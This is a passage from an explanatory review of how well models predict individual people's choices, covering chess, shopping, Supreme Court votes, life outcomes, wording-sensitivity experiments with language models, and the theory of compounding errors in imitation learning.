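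Other attempts have gained less. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that tuning Maia-2 to single players improved mean accuracy by 0.5%. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, added a list of 32 numbers for each player to a system built on Maia-3. For players rated above 2500, accuracy stayed at 62.8%, and the typical probability given to the player's actual move rose only from 34.3% to 34.4%. The gain was larger for weaker players but still small. It came mostly in the opening, where players have favourite sequences, and disappeared when players had less than ten seconds left.

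One possible reason is that Maia-3 already predicts much of what the earlier personal models had to learn from each player's games. Another is that 32 numbers hold less about a person than a whole retrained network does. Retraining all of Maia-3 on the 400 players from the 2020 study would show which explanation is right.

### Mistakes and expert moves

All these models predict good moves better than bad ones, but many mistakes are predictable. The University of Toronto CSSLab (2020), which built Maia, reports that when a player made a terrible move, such as giving away their queen, Maia predicted that exact move more than 25% of the time. Players also differ in the mistakes they make. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues used only moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, they identified the player 98.9% of the time, slightly more often than with all moves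 (98.3%).

A separate Maia network used the position, the players' ratings and the clock to predict whether a player was about to make such a blunder. It was right 71.7% of the time on a test set in which half the moves were blunders.

Kumar S found that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders. This happens because Otter names only the most probable move. If a player has a 70% chance of playing a sensible move and a 10% chance of each of three different blunders, the best single prediction is the sensible move, even though the player will blunder 30% of the time.

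Sampling moves from the model's probabilities can bring its overall blunder rate closer to people's. In positions where people were very short of time, Dziwniel and Lu found that the players blundered on 11.6% of moves and their model on 11.4%. A version without clock data blundered on 9.5%. When the researchers changed the clock-aware model's input to show plenty of time, its rate on the same positions fell to 9.0%. The model had learned how time pressure affects people in general, but a matching blunder rate does not mean that it blunders in the same places as a particular player.

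Predicting an expert's move can require working out the right answer, which a record of the expert's past moves does not supply. For chess players rated above 3000, Carlson raised prediction accuracy from 61.1% to 68.2% by adding Stockfish's analysis of the moves that Maia-3 rated as plausible. The gain was greatest where Maia-3's top prediction had a tactical flaw and the player had found the best alternative.

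### Online shopping

Online shops also record sequences of choices. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), a language model receives a real customer's session so far, writes a reason for the next action and then predicts the action. The study compares general-purpose models with models fine-tuned on shopping data. It calculates accuracy for each session before averaging, so that long sessions do not count more than short ones.

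*OPeRA* (2025), a public dataset for the same task, adds a profile of each customer and the customer's own reasons for earlier actions. It contains 527 sessions with an average of 11 actions. The most common clicks are on reviews (20.8%), searches (15.1%) and product options such as size (13.9%), while purchases make up 6.4%.

These shares provide simple baselines. A model that always predicted a click on a review would get the type of click right 20.8% of the time. A model that never predicted a purchase would miss every purchase but still be right 93.6% of the time about whether a click was a purchase.

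Predicting which item a customer will click is harder than predicting what kind of action they will take. *Customer-R1* (2025) trains a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its action matches the customer's. For a click, the model must name both the kind of action and the item clicked. Because its customer profiles come from surveys and interviews, they share a limitation of laboratory twins. Someone's personality and general preferences may reveal little about which of two similar kettles they will click first.

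*Large Behavior Model* (2026) instead uses one language model and customers' past purchases to predict what they will buy, how they will complete a basket and how they will respond to promotions. Purchase histories should predict regular purchases better than profiles do, but, as with Centaur, much of the accuracy could come from people repeating earlier choices. A fair test would compare the model with a rule that repeats the last basket, and would separately score the occasions when the customer bought something new.

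### Votes of Supreme Court justices

In most cases, each justice of the US Supreme Court votes to affirm or reverse a lower court's decision. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2014) predicted these votes for 1953 to 2013 with a model that combined many randomised decision trees. For each case, the model used only information available before the decision. It correctly predicted 70.9% of more than 68,000 votes and 69.7% of the outcomes in 7,700 cases. A later version, described in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016), predicted both votes and outcomes better than all its baseline models.

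The usual baseline is to predict that the side that appealed will win, because the Court reverses about 60% of the decisions it reviews. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) beat this baseline with a separate model for each justice, based on what people said at the hearings. These models correctly predicted 73% of votes in the 1998 to 2015 terms. That is higher than Katz and colleagues' 70.9%, but it is weak evidence for modeling each justice separately, since the two studies cover different periods and use different information.

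Accuracy on votes can also be high without any information about individual justices, because many decisions are unanimous. Suppose half the cases end 9–0 and half end 5–4. A predictor that always picked the winning side and assigned every justice to it would be right about all the votes in the first half and 56% in the second, or 78% overall. That is more accurate than both models, but it would miss every dissent. Errors also cluster by case, and the Court issues only 70 to 90 opinions a term, so its roughly 700 votes provide far fewer than 700 independent tests.

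Researchers have used language models more to compare opinions than to forecast votes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to rule on cases as a Supreme Court judge would, then compared their rulings with the votes of 15 justices. The 32 models differed less from one another than the justices did, and most agreed about equally often with justices appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents. The models gave their own rulings rather than predicting how a particular justice would vote. To test such predictions, researchers would need cases decided after a model's training ended, because its training data may include the results of older ones.

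### Life outcomes

In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their households, including the teenager's school grades and perseverance, and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The data came from a study that had repeatedly interviewed more than 4,200 American families since the children's birth.

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) reports that entrants could train their models on data from 2,121 families. The organisers used data from another 530 to give feedback during the contest, and data from the remaining 1,591 for the final test.

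Entrants submitted 160 models, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all of them performed poorly. Even the best barely improved on simple statistical models. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports best scores of about 0.2 in R² for several outcomes. R² is the share of squared error a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone. If teenagers' grade averages typically differ from the mean by 0.7 points, a model with an R² of 0.2 would still typically miss by about 0.63 points.

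However, this result compares well with those of digital twins. An R² of 0.2 implies a correlation across people of at least 0.45, more than twice the typical correlation in the Columbia mega-study. The Challenge looks worse partly because people expected detailed records of a child's whole life to predict much more.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests that the scores were low because lives may be inherently unpredictable over the six years between the latest data available to entrants and the outcomes. *Predictability of Complex Systems* adds that the outcomes were noisy or rare, and that many random shocks in those years went unrecorded. For example, a parent might lose a job when the child is 13, which answers given at age nine would not show.

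*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* selected 45 families for interviews, deliberately including teenagers whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. Interviews can reveal events and relationships that the surveys did not cover and that more powerful algorithms could not recover from the existing data.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) applied a common method to hundreds of life outcomes and again found poor predictions, so the choice of six outcomes does not seem to explain the earlier result.

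Some outcomes look predictable only because they accumulate. *Predictability of Complex Systems* gives the example of the h-index, which is 20 for a scientist with 20 papers that have each received at least 20 citations. Because this number almost never falls, today's value predicts the value in five years well, but it is little help in predicting whether the scientist's next papers will be influential.

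### Comparing the records

| Record | Decisions recorded per person | How often similar situations recur | What the baseline explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 40 per game, over thousands of games for frequent players | Exact positions rarely recur after the opening, but patterns do | General models predict 52–57% of moves |
| Shopping (OPeRA) | About 11 per session | The same kinds of page recur constantly | The most common type of click accounts for 21% of clicks |
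| Supreme Court | About 2,300 votes per justice, on average | Legal questions recur in new cases | The side that appealed wins about 60% of the time |
| Life outcomes | One result for each outcome | A person reaches age 15 only once | None of the differences between people |

Chess gives the clearest measure of what personal data adds, because researchers can compare a model of one player with a strong model of similar players. The gain has ranged from almost nothing to about five points, even though the rules never change and some players have more than a million recorded moves. Gains in laboratory tasks were similar, at roughly three points for both Chen and colleagues and Cross-Centaur. The court models beat their baseline by more, but that baseline uses no information about the case or the justice, so much of their advantage may come from case information.

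The noise ceiling for chess is unknown. Tang and colleagues put it far below 100% for amateurs, but positions seldom repeat outside the opening, so game records alone are not enough to measure it.

All these records cover only the situations people met. A shop that has never halved its prices has no data on how a customer would react if it did. People also partly choose their situations, so a chess player who always starts with the same move leaves no evidence of how they would handle other openings. The people with the longest records may also be unusual, as the few who play 5,000 games of online chess surely are. Most of those games are fast. Even with more than half their time left, the players in Dziwniel and Lu's data took only 4.5 seconds per move on average, so the games provide little evidence about decisions made after long thought.

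Life outcomes also depend on much more than a person's choices. A teenager's grades depend on teachers, illness and family events as well as effort, and an adult's income can fall because an employer closes. Even a perfect model of how someone decides would mispredict these outcomes, so the Challenge's low scores are only weak evidence that people's decisions are hard to predict.

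## Tests with new tasks, new wording and time to think

Experimenters can create situations that no existing record covers. They can change one feature, such as the participants or a single word in a question, and check whether a model's predictions are still accurate. Most of these experiments concern average choices, but a model that misses how people in general react to a change will often be wrong about individuals too.

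### From laboratory to online participants

The 2015 and 2018 gambling contests used people in university laboratories, while the much larger choices13k dataset came from online workers. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes models trained on one source and tested on the other. The table shows the mean squared errors of a neural network first trained to reproduce BEAST's predictions, with the typical error in brackets.

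| Training data | 2015 laboratory test | choices13k test |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choices | 0.0053 (7 points) | 0.0277 (17 points) |
| Online choices | 0.0138 (12 points) | 0.0100 (10 points) |

The online dataset has more than a hundred times as many training problems, but the network trained on it predicted laboratory choices worse than BEAST did (0.0098).

Laboratory and online participants differed most clearly when one gamble was plainly better. For example, gamble A might pay $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, while gamble B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. A is at least as likely as B to pay any given amount or more. In nearly all problems of this kind, the better gamble received 84% to 100% of laboratory choices and 62% to 97% of online choices.

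The researchers suspected that online workers had similar preferences to laboratory participants but chose less carefully. They tested this by adding two kinds of noise to the laboratory network's predictions and fitting the amounts to the online data. In the best fit, 27.6% of people guess at random. For the rest, the model multiplies the log-odds of each choice by 0.62, which moves the predictions closer to 50%. If the network predicts that 95% of laboratory participants will choose a gamble, this multiplication lowers the figure to 86%, and including the guessers lowers it to 76%.

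Adding this noise cut the laboratory network's error on the online test from 0.0277 to 0.0153, which closed most of the gap with the network trained online. It also raised the error on the laboratory test to 0.0143, so neither version predicts both groups well. Noise plausibly explains the gap, but the groups also differed in other ways, and the researchers chose the amount of noise after seeing the online choices.

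How well a model can predict one person depends on the kind of noise in the data. If some workers guess, no model can predict their choices, but a personal model could still do well for the other workers. The same person may also choose carefully in a laboratory and carelessly at home. A model fitted to their laboratory choices would then be right about their preferences but would overestimate how reliably they follow them at home.

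### Gambles described in words

Outside experiments, people seldom see exact probabilities. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) used 1,000 pairs of gambles that a language model had described without numbers. About 31 people chose between the gambles in each pair, and their bonus depended on the chosen gamble's actual payoff.

In one pair, option A paid 1 for certain and option B paid either 2 or 5, so B was better whatever happened. The description of A mentioned its consistency and lack of high rewards, while the description of B mentioned risk-takers and a larger possible gain. Both descriptions were accurate, but a cautious reader who didn't see the numbers could sensibly choose A.

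Marantz and Plonsky compared ordinary language models with several methods that used ideas from BEAST. The task was to predict the share of people who chose option A for each of 100 held-out pairs.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on choices between gambles in words and in numbers | 0.0110 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on choices between gambles in words | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on choices in words and on BEAST's predictions | 0.0123 |
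| Language model acting as participants | 0.0170 |
| Language model acting as participants with BEAST-inspired personalities | 0.0220 |
| Statistical model using BEAST-inspired features taken from the text | 0.0395 |

The methods without theory predicted better, although theory had improved predictions in the contests with numbers. When Marantz and Plonsky repeated the comparison on numerical gambles from choices13k, the theory-based BEAST-GB again had a lower error than GPT-4o, about 0.009 compared with 0.010. That test had only 104 problems, so part of the small lead may be due to chance.

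BEAST calculates with payoffs and probabilities. The descriptions in words left these out, so a language model had to guess, for instance, which option had the better worst case. The method may have failed at this step, so the result with words does not show that BEAST's psychological assumptions are wrong for such gambles. Real choices between numerical gambles also improved GPT-4o's predictions for gambles in words, which suggests that people's choices in the two formats have something in common.

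GPT-4o's best error is already close to the lowest possible. With 31 people making one choice each, chance alone gives the observed share a squared error of 0.008 if choices split evenly, and 0.005 if they split 80 to 20. Fine-tuned language models can therefore predict fairly well how a group will respond to a verbal description, provided the models have trained on hundreds of similar descriptions. The study did not include predictions of which option each person would choose.

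### Small changes in wording

In earlier research, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words, or even one letter, in 30 of those scenarios, which greatly altered their meaning. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four language models.

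| Change in the scenario | Average human rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him becomes to "shave" him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners becomes "rightfully" | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Trying to find a lost briefcase's "owner" becomes its "key" | 3.4 → −0.5 | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" becomes "rats" | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

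The changes moved people's average ratings by a mean of 2.20 points. They moved GPT-4o-mini's ratings by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at 0.64 or lower on the new ones. Centaur did no better than the Llama model it came from, so training on millions of human choices had not made it more sensitive to these changes.

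Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to similar text instead of similar meaning. Their data support a weaker claim, because the models did react to some changes, as the example of the rats shows, and the answers of Llama and Centaur shifted about half as far as people's did. The researchers also chose changes that altered the text slightly but the meaning greatly, which is the hardest case for such models. All four models date from 2024 or are based on models from then or earlier, so newer ones may well avoid these particular mistakes. Still, the experiment shows that a model can reach a correlation of 0.95 on familiar questions and make large errors on questions that look almost the same.

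People also disagreed more about the new scenarios. The typical standard deviation of their ratings rose from about 1.6 to 2.2 points, so the variance roughly doubled. Even a perfect prediction of the average rating would have been much less accurate for each individual. Some participants may have misread a strange sentence, and others may have disagreed about whether running during a marathon in order to win is ethical or merely normal. Only a second session with the same people could separate misreadings from lasting differences.

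Models can also react too much to wording. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) told participants that 100 people were trapped in a tunnel. One plan would save 25 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Half the participants read the same plans described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. After a simple conversation with a chatbot, the wording shifted people's choices by about as much as a change from 45% to 55%. It shifted GPT-4.1's predictions by as much as a change from 11% to 89%.

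### Conversations about something else

The tunnel problem was one of six decisions in that study, which had 1,648 participants. Each person first chatted with a bot about an unrelated subject, such as music or banks, and then faced one decision. GPT-4.1 predicted the choice from the person's demographic details and the conversation.

In one version of a decision about travel, adding the conversation raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 43% to 86%. This is weak evidence that conversations reveal how a person will choose, because the version had only 44 participants and the model made the same prediction for all of them. With the conversation, it predicted that everyone would drive, and 38 did. Given the decision alone, it had predicted that everyone would take public transport.

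The investment decision had the same problem. Participants chose between a moderate-risk company and a high-risk one, and some read that they had already inherited shares in one of them. Adding the conversation raised accuracy from 62% to 76%. The accuracies for the six groups work out to 248 correct predictions out of 327. The average-person baseline, which always predicts the more common choice in each group, would have been right 249 times.

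Pilli and Nallur also replaced everything the participants had typed with random text, and accuracy barely changed. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports the same result for 1,100 of the same people, so it adds little independent evidence. Both experiments indicate that the models used the form of the conversation and ignored most of what the person had written.

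The transcripts may have contained little that the models could use, since knowing whether someone likes pop music barely helps predict how they would invest an inheritance. These experiments show that adding a transcript can improve predictions without adding knowledge of the person, but they can't show how well a model would use words that bear directly on the decision.

### Promises kept and broken

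Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, tested how language models use people's statements about what they intend to do. They used an earlier dataset in which 42 students at a Chinese university each played six rounds of a game with each of five chatbots. Before every round, the student and the chatbot could talk. If both then cooperated, each earned 2 points. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 3 points and the cooperator earned none. If both defected, neither earned any. A student therefore had a reason to promise cooperation whatever they intended to do.

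Eight language models with publicly available weights predicted each student's decisions. The table covers the rounds in which the student had announced a decision. In both conditions, the models also saw what both players had done earlier in the game.

| Student's statement | Rounds | Accuracy without the conversation | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 470 | 76% | 95% |
| Broken | 176 | 65% | 17% |
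| All | 646 | 73% | 74% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because the gains on kept promises cancelled the losses on broken ones. Believing every statement would have given the right prediction in 470 of the 646 rounds, or 73%. The conversation mainly moved the errors to the rounds in which students broke their word, and those rounds contained nearly half of all defections.

The models gave too much weight to what students said, particularly when a student said they would do something they had not yet done in that game. Students kept 40% of these promises, but the models gave them an average probability of 69% with the conversation and 13% without it.

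Zhang and colleagues corrected much of this with a simple change: they added a record of what the student had announced in each earlier round and what they had then done. The predicted probability for these unusual promises fell from 69% to 40%, exactly the observed rate. There were only 53 such rounds, from 20 students, so the exact match is partly luck. After a student had broken a promise, the record lowered the predicted chance of cooperation from 60% to 40%, still above the actual rate of 29%.

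The models also underestimated how much students' cooperation depended on the chatbot they faced. Students cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with an agreeable chatbot and 54.5% with an extraverted one, while the models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%, even though they had the transcripts and earlier moves for both. Their average prediction across all five chatbots was almost exactly right, so a student's general tendency to cooperate was a poor guide to how they would treat a particular partner.

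The stakes were low, and Zhang and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might judge promises better. The same difficulty affects digital twins, which also rely on what people say about themselves.

### Predicting people as too rational

In the travel decision, GPT-4.1 at first predicted the environmentally better choice for everyone, though most people drove. Language models often err in this direction. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), by Ryan Liu and colleagues, compared several leading models with a large set of human choices between gambles. Whether simulating people or predicting their choices, the models followed expected value more closely than people did. Digital twins have a related fault, hyper-rationality.

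Liu and colleagues also found that when people interpret others' behaviour, they tend to assume it is rational, and that the models' interpretations closely matched people's. This may be because written language contains many more explanations of behaviour than records of it. Someone who writes about a friend's odd purchase will usually give a sensible motive, even if the friend bought it on a whim.

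Telling a model to be less rational does not reliably solve the problem. Pilli and Nallur's second paper covered three decisions and measured precision, the share of a model's predictions of a given choice that were correct. GPT-4.1 scored 0.685 when asked to answer naturally, but 0.553 when told to be highly susceptible to biases, because it exaggerated them. GPT-5 is better at reasoning, but this did not make it better at predicting people who weren't reasoning carefully. The same instruction raised its score from 0.595 to 0.615, which was still below GPT-4.1's best score.

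### Why reasoning is hard to predict from past choices

A record of someone's choices doesn't show the reasons for them. Suppose a woman has refused three jobs in another city that paid less than her current one. She may have refused because of the move, the pay or both. The record fits all three explanations, but they give different predictions for a fourth job that is in another city and pays more. If she thinks about the offer for a week, she may also consider something that never came up before, such as her father's health.

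A prediction can also go wrong at many points in a long chain of reasoning. If a model has a 95% chance of correctly predicting each of ten steps, and errors are independent, it will predict the whole chain correctly about 60% of the time. It could still predict the conclusion more often. On a yes/no question, its accuracy would be about 80% if wrong chains led to the right answer half the time.

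Strategic reasoning is especially hard to predict because one more step can reverse the choice. For example, a child hides a coin in one hand and a friend guesses which. The child used the left hand last time and might now switch to the right to be unpredictable. But if the child expects the friend to foresee the switch, the left hand is the better choice. Knowing that the child thinks ahead therefore doesn't help predict the choice without knowing how many steps ahead.

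Time to think can also make people easier to predict. When a question has a right answer, people who reason well tend to reach it, and a model that can work out the answer doesn't need to know much about them. For example, Carlson's predictions of top players' chess moves improved with a strong program's analysis. Reflection should help prediction least on questions where thoughtful people continue to disagree, such as many questions of value.

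### Evidence on deliberation

There is little direct evidence on how well models predict one person's considered judgement. Nearly all the data come from quick decisions, which took only seconds in the gambling contest and in online chess. Pilli and Nallur's participants took between 13 and 28 seconds on average to reply to the chatbot. Supreme Court votes are an exception, because the justices read written arguments and hold a hearing first. But so many of their decisions are unanimous that accuracy on those votes is a poor measure of how well a model predicts one justice's reasoning.

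Pilli and Nallur varied how much mental effort people made in a conversation just before deciding. Some participants answered simple questions, while others had to compare and remember details of four artists, homes or banks. In the tunnel problem, the effect of the wording was equivalent to a change from 45% to 55% after the simple conversation and from 32% to 68% after the demanding one. The effect of the wording was also larger after the demanding conversation in the travel decision. GPT-4.1's predictions changed in the right direction for the tunnel problem but in the wrong direction for the travel decision.

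This is weak evidence that people are more sensitive to wording when their minds are busy. The paper reports both increases as statistically significant, but with about 44 people in each group, the standard formula gives a margin of error large enough that either increase could be due to chance. The experiment also made thinking harder but didn't test the effect of extra time, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on someone's quick answers could predict their answers after reflection.

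A direct test would record a person's first answer, ask again after a day of reading or a discussion with someone who disagrees, and have a model forecast the second answer. The forecast would have to be more accurate than assuming that people keep their first answer. Whether the model had seen the discussion would also matter, because predicting someone's response to a known argument is easier than predicting which arguments they will encounter or think of.

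Zhang and colleagues describe a 2026 study of strategic reasoning by Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann, in which GPT-5 predicted players' choices in three games from what they had said beforehand. On average, GPT-5 was more accurate than human forecasters, but much less accurate for players who defected than for those who cooperated. Each game was played once, so the researchers could not test whether a record of the same player's earlier choices would have improved the predictions.

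The best-known attempt to copy one thinker's considered views is *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), by Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer from the five. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

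The experiment shows that even an old model could write answers that specialists found believable, but it did not measure whether those answers agreed with Dennett's. An expert could mistake an answer for Dennett's because it copied his style, even if he rejected the view, or recognize an answer as the model's because it stated his view clumsily. Dennett had also published on such questions for decades, so the model could learn from far more of his reasoning than most people write down. A stricter test would use a question the person had never discussed, record a single answer from the model in advance, and have the person judge whether its conclusion and reasons matched their own.

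## How prediction errors add up when a machine acts in a person's place

A machine that acts in a person's place, like Centaur when it generates a whole session, has no record of the person's real choices to correct it. Its actions affect what happens next, so one wrong action can lead to a situation the person would never have been in.

### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to build an imitator is behavioural cloning, which means training a model to output the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, point out that language models learn by a special case of this method. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text.

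Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver who keeps to the middle of the lane. If the model drifts towards the kerb, it sees views that are rare in the recordings, so it is more likely to make another mistake. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that compounding mistakes can make the total error grow with the square of the number of steps.

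To see why, take a task with *T* steps that each cost between 0 and 1. The imitator makes mistakes in a share ε of the situations the demonstrator meets. Until its first mistake, the imitator is in situations the demonstrator could also have reached, so ε applies. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the run is therefore at most *T*ε. After that mistake, nothing limits the imitator's errors, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, or at most *T* in total. Multiplying the two gives

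expected extra cost ≤ *T*ε × *T* = *T*²ε

An imitator with a 1% error rate has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of departing from the demonstrator at least once in 100 steps, if errors are independent. The expected number of mistakes would be 1 if errors did not compound, but the worst-case bound is 100, or a mistake at every step. The actual number depends on how a mistake affects later steps.

| Effect of a mistake | When mistakes happen | Expected extra cost |
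|---|---|---|
| Spoils only its own step | At any time | 1 |
| Spoils every step until another mistake cancels it | Equally often at every step | 29 |
| Spoils every later step | Equally often at every step | 37 |
| Spoils every later step | Always at the first step | 100 |

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites the formula by Kääriäinen that gives the figure of 29. The last row shows that an imitator can reach the bound. If it is always wrong at the first step and would be right at the other 99, its average error rate is 1%, but it never gets to the situations it would handle correctly.

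Errors can grow even faster in robot control. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that they can double with each step. At that rate, a deviation of a thousandth of a millimetre would exceed a metre after 20 steps. Predicting the demonstrator's actions from earlier states reduces this growth.

A wrong prediction is not always a mistake in this sense. If a person is indifferent between two options and picks each half the time, an imitator that tosses a coin copies them perfectly but still mispredicts about half their choices. For an imitator, ε should measure the gap between its probabilities and the demonstrator's, which is usually smaller than the share of choices it fails to predict.

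### Asking the demonstrator during training

Ross and colleagues reduce compounding errors with a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). A model first learns from the demonstrator's own runs. It then acts, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labelled situations to the data, trains a new model on all of it, and repeats the process. The data then includes views from near the kerb, along with how the driver would steer back.

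The extra cost is now at most *uT*ε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches. The number *u* is the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the demonstrator took over right afterwards. If the driver could always recover at a cost of 3, the bound for 100 steps at a 1% error rate would be 3 instead of 100. But if a mistake can wreck the car, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before.

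Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods. DAgger finds an imitator's weaknesses by letting it act before it is fully trained. A crash during training is harmless in a game but might do harm in a real task.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

Behavioural cloning can sometimes avoid this growth without asking the demonstrator further questions. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that gives the conditions for this.

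The idea is easiest to see with a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose the developer has a list of *N* candidate policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions, and one of them is the demonstrator's. A candidate that departs from the demonstrator in a share *q* of complete runs has a chance of at most e^(−*qn*) of matching all of *n* recorded runs. The chance that any such candidate survives is at most *N*e^(−*qn*). Setting this equal to a small risk δ gives

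*q* = ln(*N*/δ)/*n*

The formula does not depend on the length of the run. With a million candidates, 1,842 recorded runs and a 1% risk, *q* is 1%. A candidate that fits all the recordings will differ from the demonstrator in at most 1% of complete runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. A longer run gives more chances to rule out each wrong candidate, so the error rate per step falls as runs get longer. A 1% chance of departing at some point in 100 steps is an error rate of about 0.01% per step, which makes *T*²ε about 1.

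The result has several conditions:

- The demonstrator's policy must be among the candidates, an assumption known as realisability.
- The number of candidates must not grow with the length of the run, as it would if the model learned a separate rule for every step.
- The imitator must act in the same environment as the one in the recordings.
- The total cost of a run must have a fixed limit. If every step can add a cost of 1, the bound still grows in proportion to *T*, though no longer with its square.
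- The actions must be distinct options. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that imitation is much harder when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel.

People also behave less consistently than the demonstrator in this example. In repeated gambles, they make the same choice only 76% to 90% of the time. For a demonstrator who varies, Foster, Block and Misra's result requires training with log-likelihood, and the guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of runs. If each run gets a quality score between 0 and 1, the same 1,842 recordings guarantee only that the imitator's average score is at most 0.14 below the demonstrator's. Reducing this to 0.01 would take about 370,000 recordings. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues that when the expert's feedback is noisy, it is worth going back to asking the expert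 about the situations the learner reaches.

Rohatgi and colleagues examined what happens when none of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly. They measured the difference between two policies by a squared distance between the probabilities that the policies give to complete runs. Even if one candidate is very close to the demonstrator, ordinary training may pick another whose squared distance is about *T* times as large, where *T* is the number of steps in a run. A squared distance of 0.0001 could become roughly 0.01 over 100 steps and 1 over 10,000, at which point the imitator may act very little like the demonstrator.

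The recordings contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the known method is too slow to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that every training method that adds up errors step by step has the problem, including methods that query the demonstrator during training. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) relies on a version of realisability but cites a 2025 method by Moulin and colleagues that imitates a single expert without it.

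### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

All these results assume that the task can restart after a failure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda instead study an imitator that acts in a single run with no restarts and can hand any decision to the demonstrator.

The imitator gives each candidate model of the demonstrator a weight, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. It considers a model only if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models it considers gives to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator instead.

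| Model | Weight | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |

A lower α makes the imitator more cautious. If α is 0.2, it ignores model 3, takes action A 80% of the time and action B 10%, and asks the remaining 10%. If α is 0.05, it uses all three models, takes A 30% of the time and B 10%, and asks the remaining 60%.

This rule limits how much more likely a bad action can become. If the true model is among the serious ones, the imitator acting on its own never takes an action more often than the demonstrator would. The demonstrator may also take that action when asked, which raises the total slightly. Suppose model 1 is the true one and α is 0.2. The imitator takes B 10% of the time and asks another 10% of the time. The demonstrator takes B in a tenth of those cases, for a total of 11%. In general, an imitator that asks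 with probability θ makes an action at most 1 + θ times as likely. If θ is 1% at each of 100 steps, a bad event becomes at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely, so a one-in-a-million event would stay below three in a million.

Nobody knows in advance how often the imitator will ask, so Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a limit. If θ is the chance of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over the whole unending run is at most

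*s* = *k*(24/*w* + 12)/α³

Here *k* is the number of possible actions and *w* is the weight the imitator gives the true model at the start. The sum can be finite only if questions keep becoming rarer, although they may never stop. The probability that the true model always stays among the serious ones is at least 1 − α/*w*.

They also prove a limit for bad events. If an event has probability *p* with the demonstrator acting for *t* steps, then the probability that it happens with the imitator, while the true model remains among the serious ones, is at most about

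*t*²*s* / (ln(*t*²*s*/27*p*))³

apart from a small correction to the logarithm. As *p* approaches zero, so does this limit, but extremely slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of *p*.

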